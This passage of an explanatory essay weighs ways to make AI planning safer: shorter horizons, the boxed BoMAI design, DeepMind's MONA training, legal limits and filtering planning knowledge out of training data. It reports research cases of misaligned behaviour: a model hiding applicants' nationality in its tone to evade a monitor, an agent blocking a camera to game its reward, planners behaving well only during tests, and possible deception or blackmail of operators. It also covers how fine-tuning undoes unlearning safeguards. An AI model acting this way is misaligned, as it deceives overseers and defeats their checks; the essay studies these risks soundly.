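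The choice of $H$, the event the guardrail watches for, is also a human decision, and they call it very difficult. If the choice is wrong, the guardrail gives little protection. The analysis also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which may be false when a hospital or power grid depends on the answer.

The paper is theoretical and reports no trained Scientist AI. Building one as designed would be expensive, because the predictor can't start from an existing language model and needs a large dataset in the new format. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment, fine-tuning an existing model on sorted data with the new objective. This could show whether the method improves honesty and reasoning, but the model would keep whatever it had learned from imitating people.

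They also exclude the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. This exclusion matters most for the proposal to remove the planning loop, because LawZero describes its current research as heading toward such agents. LawZero also plans to use the Scientist AI to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions. Those systems would still have their own planning loops and goals, even if the predictor had none.

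## The case for keeping the planner but limiting its horizon and reach

Another way to make planning loops safer is to limit how far ahead they look and what they can affect. A route finder already has both limits, since it compares journeys that end within hours and can only display the result. On this view, a planner becomes dangerous when it considers distant consequences in its choices and can affect enough of the world to prepare for them. A developer who limits both could keep a system that plans well, instead of leaving the planning to the people who use a predictor.

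### Where gathering starts to pay

The gathering problem shows why the horizon matters so much. Over $N$ steps, an agent that works throughout earns $N$, while one that spends the first three steps gathering earns $2(N-3)$. Gathering therefore pays when

$$2(N-3) > N, \quad \text{that is, when } N > 6.$$

In an endless run with discount factor $\gamma$, working forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Gathering first delays the income by three steps and doubles it, so it is worth $2\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. The common factor cancels, and gathering pays when

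$$2\gamma^3 > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma > \sqrt[3]{1/2} \approx 0.794.$$

At $\gamma = 0.79$, working is worth 4.76 and gathering first is worth 4.70. At $\gamma = 0.80$, the figures are 5.00 and 5.12, so raising $\gamma$ by 0.01 reverses the plan. The planner's model of the problem, its rewards and its dozen lines of code are the same in both cases. A language model in its place could explain the derivation equally well at either setting.

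This makes the horizon attractive to control, because the designer can set a number without changing the planner's knowledge. But the safe setting depends on the environment. If $k$ steps of gathering multiply output by $m$, gathering is worthwhile at any discount factor above $m^{-1/k}$. If three steps of gathering provided equipment that raised output tenfold, gathering would be worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.464, or in any run of four steps or more.

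The threshold also depends on what the agent already has. At $\gamma = 0.75$, an agent with nothing gathered prefers to work. But if someone else has already completed one of the three gathering steps, completing the other two is worth $2 \times 0.75^2$, or 1.125 times as much as working. A designer who tests a discount factor where resources take many steps to gather can't assume it will have the same effect where they take few.

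### What the power-seeking theorems cover

One invented problem doesn't show how common such incentives are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved results about this for whole classes of Markov decision processes with finitely many states. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

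$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[ V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \right].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best achievable value under $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in the state, and the fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

For example, suppose an agent at a fork can go left into a room with no exit, or right into a room where it can stay or move on to a third room, which also has no exit. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The left room has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The first room on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

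Turner and colleagues use a swap of rewards to show that going right tends to be optimal. If the rewards make left the better choice, exchanging the reward of the left room with that of the first room on the right makes right better, because right then offers what left used to offer and possibly more. Every assignment of rewards that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right. Turner and colleagues say that optimal policies "tend to" do something when it is optimal for at least half of the ways of distributing the same rewards among the states.

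In this example, the probability that right is optimal rises steadily as the horizon lengthens, with no threshold. It is $1/2 + \gamma/6$, which is 50% when only the next reward counts, 58% at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 65% at $\gamma = 0.9$. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which restates the theorems, also notes that this theorem holds at any discount rate. A short horizon can therefore weaken the incentive to keep options open without removing it.

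The theorem applies only if the options available after one action contain an exact copy of those available after the other, and the agent has no other route to either set. The gathering problem doesn't qualify, because an agent that works for one step can still gather afterwards.

Turner and colleagues need to assume less symmetry when an agent maximizes average reward over an endless future ($\gamma = 1$). Such agents tend not to end up in any one resting state if they could reach others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown when shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. They give the example of Pac-Man without its usual scoring, where most reward functions favour staying alive because a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), shows that the share of reward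 functions that favour avoiding such states can be much larger than half. In a toy environment from the original paper, it raises the guaranteed share that favour avoiding the dead end to three quarters.

Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about accumulating resources, the behaviour in the gathering problem, and it concerns discount factors close to 1. Their theorems describe optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have in complicated environments. The theorems also give equal weight to every way of distributing the rewards, although designers don't choose rewards at random. They modestly support limiting horizons, because the most broadly applicable result about avoiding shutdown concerns agents that consider an endless future without discounting it. They don't establish a horizon below which a planner is safe.

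### An agent that plans to the end of an episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a design that limits both the planner's horizon and its reach. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the reward for every remaining step is zero.

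BoMAI chooses actions to maximize its reward in the current episode. Those actions can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then the operator has entered all of the episode's rewards. Power over the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it maximizes, even if BoMAI can work out exactly how to gain such power.

The two limits depend on each other. Without the episode limit, BoMAI could persuade the operator to leave the sealed room and do something that would raise its later rewards. If it had the episode limit but also an internet connection, it could act on the outside world before the episode ended. Even with both limits, the design doesn't stop BoMAI from gathering whatever is useful inside the room, including influence over the operator. The design also needs a room that is actually sealed, and achieving that is harder than assuming it in a theorem,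 as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 demonstrated.

Within these limits, BoMAI considers every computable model of the world, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plans optimally for the most probable one. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor acts less and less often and that, in the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, though they expect it to earn far more. No real computer could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

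The difficulty is that two models of BoMAI's reward can fit its whole history equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator types, and in the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two models make different predictions only if somebody tampers with the memory. Under the second model, BoMAI would have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later rewrites the stored rewards, and the end of the episode would no longer limit how far ahead it plans.

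Past observations can't distinguish the two models if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that favors models needing less working memory. Each model gets $\ell$ cells of working memory for predicting events during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A model that follows events outside the room during an episode should need more cells than one that follows only the room. At $\beta = 0.1$, twenty extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of $10^{20}$, and data can't offset this if the two models make the same predictions.

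Cohen and colleagues prove that, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous property needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. As evidence that larger systems take more memory to model, they report that memory use grew with environment size among the better agents on a public leaderboard. This is weak evidence for an assumption about models of everything outside a room.

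The word "eventually" also excludes the early episodes. For these, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

BoMAI could still deceive or threaten the operator. It gains by offering a convincing solution, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, because operators who discover a mistake can return with a better understanding and try again. They are more concerned about blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

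Doing nothing is not much use as a general policy, though. An operator who asks for a drug design or a piece of software wants to take it outside and use it. The theorem gives a reason to think BoMAI wouldn't make the design harmful to gain outside power, but the design could still be harmful because BoMAI optimized it to impress the operator.

### One step at a time, with an overseer's foresight

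BoMAI exists only as mathematics. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) shortens the horizon in the training of language models. It addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model learns a series of steps that together earn a high reward in a way the designers would reject, although no single step would earn it alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adjusts the action according to only

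$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. In effect the discount factor is zero, and any foresight has to come from $r^A$.

In the gathering problem, an agent trained only on immediate reward always works, because working gives a reward of 1 and gathering gives 0. Suppose instead that the overseer scores each action by its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, taken from the table of best totals. With ten steps remaining, working scores 1 + 12 = 13 and gathering scores 0 + 14 = 14, so the agent gathers, even though its training compares only one score per action. If the overseer disapproves of gathering and gives it no credit, the agent works, however long the run is. The overseer's scores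 therefore determine which long plans the agent learns.

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about incentives. An ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state, reward and approval of the current step. Because approval is included, a MONA agent could still gain by misleading a human rater, but it gains nothing by preparing a deception for a later step.

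### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. The methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

In one environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned reward by passing those tests. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on thorough tests that the model hadn't seen. Across ten runs of each method, MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs.

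In another environment, the same kind of model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the rewrite.

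The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to evade the monitor. The data marked English applicants for rejection, and the model described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the difference in tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the original applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

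A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide the information. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The last environment was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could then push both boxes in and score twice. With a one-step horizon and approval based on an honest strategy, the agent pushed one box in as intended. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera.

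These results show that shortening the training horizon can prevent a hack that nobody has detected. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the longer task was a toy problem. The programming experiment also needed an unusual prompt that told the model to be a bad programmer, because without it the model was already too good for training to improve. A fourth environment, in which two models bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion the researchers expected, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents it.

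### What the short horizon costs

Almost by definition, a MONA agent earns less measured reward than one trained on the full sequence. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it.

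An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval measures how well an expert would do after each action, and training works perfectly, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as one step of improvement over the expert, whereas imitation gives none. When they added noise to the approval in the grid environment, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, although even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good performance without the hack. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and thought monitoring was a better first option for them.

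*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) measures a related loss of accuracy when a model chooses actions rather than when it trains. Language-model agents answered questions by moving through a network of facts, one link at a time. When they took whichever next step scored best, their accuracy fell rapidly as questions required more links, mostly because they committed early to steps that looked good but didn't lead to the answer. Agents that used the same model but looked ahead before choosing could avoid such mistakes and recover from those they made. Developers who want agents for long tasks therefore have a reason to lengthen the horizon unless an overseer can supply good foresight.

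A one-step horizon also offers little protection if a single step can contain a whole plan. In the programming environment, the model could have cheated in one step by writing a program that listed the expected answers, and MONA does not prevent that. An agent that writes and runs its own software in one step could do much more. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can accurately evaluate. They acknowledge that this could severely restrict systems much more capable than people, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

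### How long-run goals can come back

Approval is the obvious route by which multi-step strategies could return, because its purpose is to give a short-sighted learner information about the future. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan environment, they let a fixed copy of the model make the decision after each rewritten application, and used the result as approval for the rewriting. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to coordinate with the fixed copy, again by hiding nationality in the tone.

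A learned value estimate raises the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning systems often train a network to predict the total future reward from each state, and its predictions would be a convenient source of approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the best possible strategy, MONA finds that strategy. They present this as evidence that the method needn't sacrifice performance. The result also means that when the reward is flawed and the best strategy is a hack, a perfect value estimate will lead the one-step learner to the hack. In the grid environment they avoided this by taking the values from a strategy that did not interfere with the camera.

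Farquhar and colleagues propose basing approval on whether a plan makes sense to the overseer, never on what it achieved. They rank ways of setting approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to approve only steps that would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues. Asking a stronger predictor, such as a betting market, allows more ambitious plans but brings back some of the risk. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal, expect a high reward and bid up the approval without telling the overseer why. The option that depends most on outcomes, in which the overseer runs the whole task and scores the result, is ordinary reinforcement learning.

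The ranking is sensible, but it has no sharp line between safe and unsafe. Overseers learn from experience, and a company would naturally improve its approval model by checking which approved actions turned out well. Each revision feeds information about outcomes back into training. If this happens every week, the system has a longer horizon than its one-step objective suggests.

A goal could also come from the network itself. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. A model that acquired a particular character elsewhere in its training might pursue a hack that MONA never rewarded. The network may also learn to plan internally, as the Sokoban network did, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that training without an explicit world model doesn't rule this out. Approval might encourage such planning, since one way to satisfy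 a far-sighted overseer is to work out what a far-sighted planner would do. This would give the network the ability to plan over a long horizon but wouldn't by itself give it a long-run goal, which is the main reason to prefer MONA to training on outcomes.

Finally, a short-sighted agent can carry out a long plan by accident. Farquhar and colleagues note that if the setup for a hack happens to pay off within the horizon, the agent may complete it for that payoff and then find the rest of the hack within reach. Similarly, the gathering agent won't start from nothing but will finish what somebody else began. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, which seems right for rare and complicated ones but is less reassuring where useful resources are readily available.

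### Limits in law

If a developer voluntarily adopts a short horizon, its competitors don't have to follow. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a legal limit in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. Michael Cohen, who designed BoMAI with Vellambi and Hutter, wrote the *Science* article with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. They argue that long-term planning agents, not only those trained by reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They also think tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, because a planner with a long enough horizon can gain by behaving well during a test.

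Cohen, Kolt and colleagues' central rule is that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They also propose mandatory reporting and strict government control of the resources needed to build such agents. This goes further than putting a far-sighted planner in a sealed room. The rule would still allow weak agents with long horizons and, at least in principle, capable ones with short horizons, such as BoMAI.

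The rule would be hard to enforce through the horizon alone. In the gathering problem, raising the discount factor from 0.79 to 0.80 can be enough to make a planner gather. An inspector could read that number in a training configuration but not in a finished network, where the horizon of any internal planning might differ anyway. Much of the proposal's practical force would therefore come from controlling the resources for building such systems, which doesn't require reading the horizon from the network. *Position* (2025) suggests instead regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which are easier to observe than a horizon.

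European rules on risk assessment already distinguish what a model can do from what it has access to. Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must assess risks including loss of control of a model. When they do, they must consider the model's capabilities, its *propensities* (how it tends to behave) and its *affordances*. Bengio and colleagues use "affordances" to mean the actions open to a system, so access to tools fits most naturally in that category.

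The distinction requires providers to consider a model's reach, which is a much weaker constraint than a fixed limit on tools or horizons. The European Commission says the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk. A business that connects one of those models to its own payment system would usually not be among them, although it decides what the model can reach.

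## The case for removing planning knowledge

Whoever runs a system can change the settings that limit its tools and horizon. If a planner has a discount factor of 0.79, someone who steals it can raise that to 0.80. Someone who downloads a language model can take a few minutes to write a scaffold that gives it internet access. A model's knowledge is harder to change because it depends on the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Knowledge that training never put into the weights is missing from every copy, including one that a company connects to its payment system or a thief runs at home.

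The strongest version of this view applies the argument to planning theory. A model that had never encountered backward induction, discounting or game theory couldn't explain them to a user or write the dozen-line solver. This would address a weakness in the other two proposals. An honest predictor can tell a user which step an ideal planner would take first, and an agent with a short horizon may contain everything it needs to plan further ahead once somebody lengthens that horizon.

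Withholding knowledge from a model is also much easier to reverse than teaching it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. They add that an advanced model without ready knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length in writing, which would give a monitor more evidence. For example, a monitor might catch a model that had to reinvent backward induction before planning a theft.

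### Arguments for withholding other knowledge

A search found no proposals to withhold decision theory, game theory or planning in particular, though some may exist. The closest is *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), which proposes removing documents about machine learning and AI safety. It argues that the less an advanced system knows about itself and about people's countermeasures, the less able it is to defeat them. The essay suggests that this might make systems much safer with almost no loss of general ability.

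*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a fuller case for withholding a broad kind of knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on systems that don't model people's preferences, approval or thinking. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticized.

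Suppose a system designs a transit network and people check the design before anyone builds it. The check is more informative if the system knows nothing about what people approve of, because a design that looks good is then probably good. A system with a detailed model of human approval may have found a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject.

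Cohen, Kolt and colleagues warned that a far-sighted planner can gain by behaving well during a safety test. If the planner couldn't work this out, its developers would learn more from the same test.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. They expect a system's behaviour to depend on its knowledge, and an error can change how that knowledge affects behaviour. They think a system with accurate models of people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. By the same reasoning, a system that knows how to plan may be only a small change away from one that plans towards the wrong goal.

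They admit that avoiding human models would be difficult. It isn't obvious how to make a system without them useful, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who designed it. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many tasks well. Removing planning theory raises a counterpart to each of these difficulties.

### Training a model without a subject

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so developers can try to keep it from learning a subject by filtering out text on that subject before pretraining starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

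A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. A program then flagged the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of the terms. In an optional second stage, a small neural network trained on labelled examples checked the flagged documents and released those it classified as harmless. This filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

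O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained the baseline model on all the data. The strong filter removed every flagged document. A weaker version did the same for most of training, but in the final phase, which gives extra weight to specialist text, it used the second stage to restore some documents.

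On the standard multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. To avoid mistaking such shortcuts for knowledge, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

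The main experiment tested whether someone with a copy of the weights could restore the missing knowledge by *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on chosen text. The researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The models substantially resisted relearning the material throughout, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after pretraining.

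The filtered models showed no drop in scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. But the models were small, with limited abilities even by 2025 standards, and O'Brien and colleagues note that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

Filtering gave much less protection when the missing facts were in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. However, none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract.

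### Filtering compared with unlearning

The alternative to filtering is *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. A leading method, RMU, trains the model to produce random internal activity on hazardous text while processing other text as before. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, reports that fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of the hazardous capability. If unrelated examples can restore the capability, the model must have kept most of the knowledge.

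Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because small models can learn enough of it to measure. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no loss in other subjects. Restoring its ability to predict medical text took about 13 times as many tokens as restoring that of a model treated with RMU.

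The absolute amounts of training data can still be tiny. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one book, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. When the researchers added training steps that pushed the model away from medical text, the figure rose to 2.09 million, or 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different subjects and measures. Learning to predict medical papers is probably easier than learning to answer expert questions.

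Filtering therefore makes tampering harder than unlearning does, but how much harder depends on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be harder, and mention that the specialist documents and test questions on several hazardous subjects cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker who wanted to restore planning theory could use free university lecture notes.

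### A theory that fits in a prompt

The attacker probably wouldn't need to train the model at all, because a few sentences in a prompt are enough to explain backward induction.

A model that can add, compare numbers and follow instructions could then fill in the table for the gathering problem. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a page of biology they had never learned, and there is little reason to expect a page of planning theory to be harder to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, notes that a model trained without a capability may also acquire it by searching the web.

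O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little to this kind of attack, because a user who can look up a dangerous fact and paste it into a prompt could have read it without the model. This is less true of planning. A user who pastes in an explanation of backward induction gets a system that can apply it to thousands of situations in a minute, which the user couldn't do by reading it. Circuit breaking would not help much either, because it would have to disrupt the model whenever a user asked it to compare totals over several steps, even for a household budget.

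How much a model can do with a method it has only just read about depends on its general ability. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text published before 1931. That cutoff excludes digital computers and nearly all formal planning theory, including Bellman's work. They gave a series of such models a few example Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few problems, all with single-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting letters forward, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

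A dozen-line solver is well beyond this, so a sufficiently ignorant model may not benefit from having the theory in its prompt. But such models also lack most of what makes modern systems useful, and Levine and colleagues found that they slowly improve at the task as they get larger. The developers most worried about planning are building very capable models, and Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective for these, because they might learn a missing subject from a few examples found with a search tool.

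### Why a filter would miss most of it

Filters work best when a subject has its own vocabulary. A document that mentions two pathogens is probably about biology, but planning theory uses common words such as "state", "action", "policy", "value" and "reward". A blocklist of these would flag government reports, insurance contracts and advertisements. A trained classifier could use context, as Rathi and Radford's does to tell a biological virus from a computer virus. Its developers would still have to decide whether it should flag a chess column, a history of a military campaign, or a program that finds the shortest path through a network.

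These documents matter because models seem to learn methods differently from facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents contributed to two models' answers. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, but for almost none of the mathematical questions.

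"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" found that a training document that helped a model with one calculation tended to help with others of the same type, even when the numbers were different. Many of the most influential documents demonstrated a procedure in formulas or code, and each contributed less than the top documents did for a factual question. The study covered only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, so it doesn't show how models learn to plan. If planning is similar, though, removing every textbook on decision theory would leave most of the relevant examples in the training data. For example, backward induction, which plans by working back from the final step, is a form of dynamic programming, and programmers also use dynamic programming to compare spellings and align DNA sequences.

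Models can also learn a subject from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English documents. Some later information got past even the 1930 cutoff, and the 13-billion-weight model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when a capability depends on precise knowledge. It worked for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. Other researchers had less success filtering out toxic text, perhaps because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic. Planning theory has some precise content, such as the exact form of the Bellman equation, but a system can use the method without knowing the equation or its name.

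A system can plan without any of the theory, as the route finder does. Listing every sequence of actions works for short problems but soon becomes impractical as they get longer. Removing the theory might make a system much less efficient at long problems until somebody supplied the method, or until the system found that it could reuse the totals from shorter problems, an idea Zermelo reached without being taught it.

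### What removal would cost

Nobody seems to have measured what a model would lose without planning theory. The results for medicine and biology are a poor guide to that loss because those subjects are easier to separate from other subjects. When Rathi and Radford tried more aggressive filters that removed up to half of all tokens, performance fell in every subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a strict filter for biology that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. A comparably strict filter for planning would have to remove large parts of mathematics, economics and computer science.

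Losing planning knowledge would affect a lot of ordinary work. Engineers use optimal control to land aircraft and run chemical plants, companies use planning methods to schedule deliveries, and biologists use game theory to explain animal behaviour. A model without this knowledge could also do harm by attempting such work anyway. A commenter on *On excluding dangerous information from training*, which proposes withholding cybersecurity knowledge, objected that the resulting model would write insecure code. Similarly, a model that didn't understand delayed effects might design a heating controller that overshoots, or recommend selling equipment that a business will need next year.

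AI safety would suffer as well. The results on power-seeking, BoMAI and MONA are parts of planning theory or applications of it, so a filtered model would be little help in checking or extending them. The Scientist AI would also be worse at predicting what planners do. In the gathering problem, it could see an agent earn nothing for three steps and fail to realize that the agent was preparing for the other seven. A guardrail with this weakness would tend to miss harmful plans whose first steps look harmless.

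A developer could reduce this drawback by training two versions of the model. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered version to the public and the complete one to trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes another method, which is to train the network so that knowledge of a subject collects in particular weights that the developer can then remove. In tests with biology, this gave a better balance between removing the subject and keeping other abilities than filtering did. But if the complete model exists, somebody can steal it, and protection again depends on controlling access.

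### Narrower removals

Withholding knowledge makes more sense when a model can't work it out and few documents contain it. A model can work out backward induction by reasoning from arithmetic, but it can't deduce which tests a particular developer runs or what that developer's monitors look for. An agent that knew when it was being watched could plan around the monitoring. Rathi and Radford mention filtering out material on monitoring written reasoning and on honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. They expect their results to extend to such material but haven't tested this. Filtering would have limited benefit for methods described in public papers, because an agent with web access can read them.

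Withholding knowledge of how people think is less promising. The Noema essay *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* argues for regulating a model's training data as well as its outputs, and mentions books and journals on neuroscience and behavioural economics. Such a rule might remove some experimental findings about how people make decisions, but a model would still learn much about persuasion from novels, letters and political speeches.

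Knowledge of particular dangerous methods is a better candidate for removal. A search can only combine actions that the system knows about, so removing knowledge of how to make a pathogen is like deleting an action from the planner's list. The planner may still be excellent at finding the best sequence of the remaining actions. *On excluding dangerous information from training* proposes this for relatively narrow fields, including cybersecurity and parts of biology.

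Some developers already filter training data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model whose weights it published. Developers of biological models have an easier job because they can exclude whole categories of data. The training data for one such model, Evo 2, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). What developers filter varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and planned filters for individual harms.

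Removing planning knowledge is most useful when the system also has limited access to outside information. A planner without knowledge of how to make a pathogen can't include that step in a plan, but if it can search the web, the plan can start with looking up the method.

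## The case that the separation will not last

If developers withhold a method from a planner and the planner looks it up, the separation has failed. Some critics expect every attempt at separation to fail, including those that keep the knowledge and remove the goal or the loop. Their reasons differ and apply to different systems, but they generally apply more to a tool that searches for plans and reports the best one than to a predictor that only estimates what is true.

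### Why a plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out

Karnofsky's tool leaves execution to a person. Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that this helps less than it seems to, and he developed the point in a 2021 dialogue with Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. They discuss a system that designs microscopic machines. Yudkowsky sees no obvious gain in safety if a person reads the system's DNA sequences and retypes them into an email, rather than the system sending them straight to a laboratory.

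In his view, the danger comes from any search strong enough to find plans that work. To illustrate this without invoking minds or motives, he imagines a faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to the most paperclips. If killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, outputs that kill them will score highly, because that link is a fact about the world.

The solver for the gathering problem can do the same on a small scale. If we add an action that takes a neighbour's equipment in one step, then with ten steps left, theft yields 18 units, gathering 14 and plain work 10, so the solver recommends theft. It does so in any run of more than two steps, even though its objective does not include the neighbour and it halts after printing the answer.

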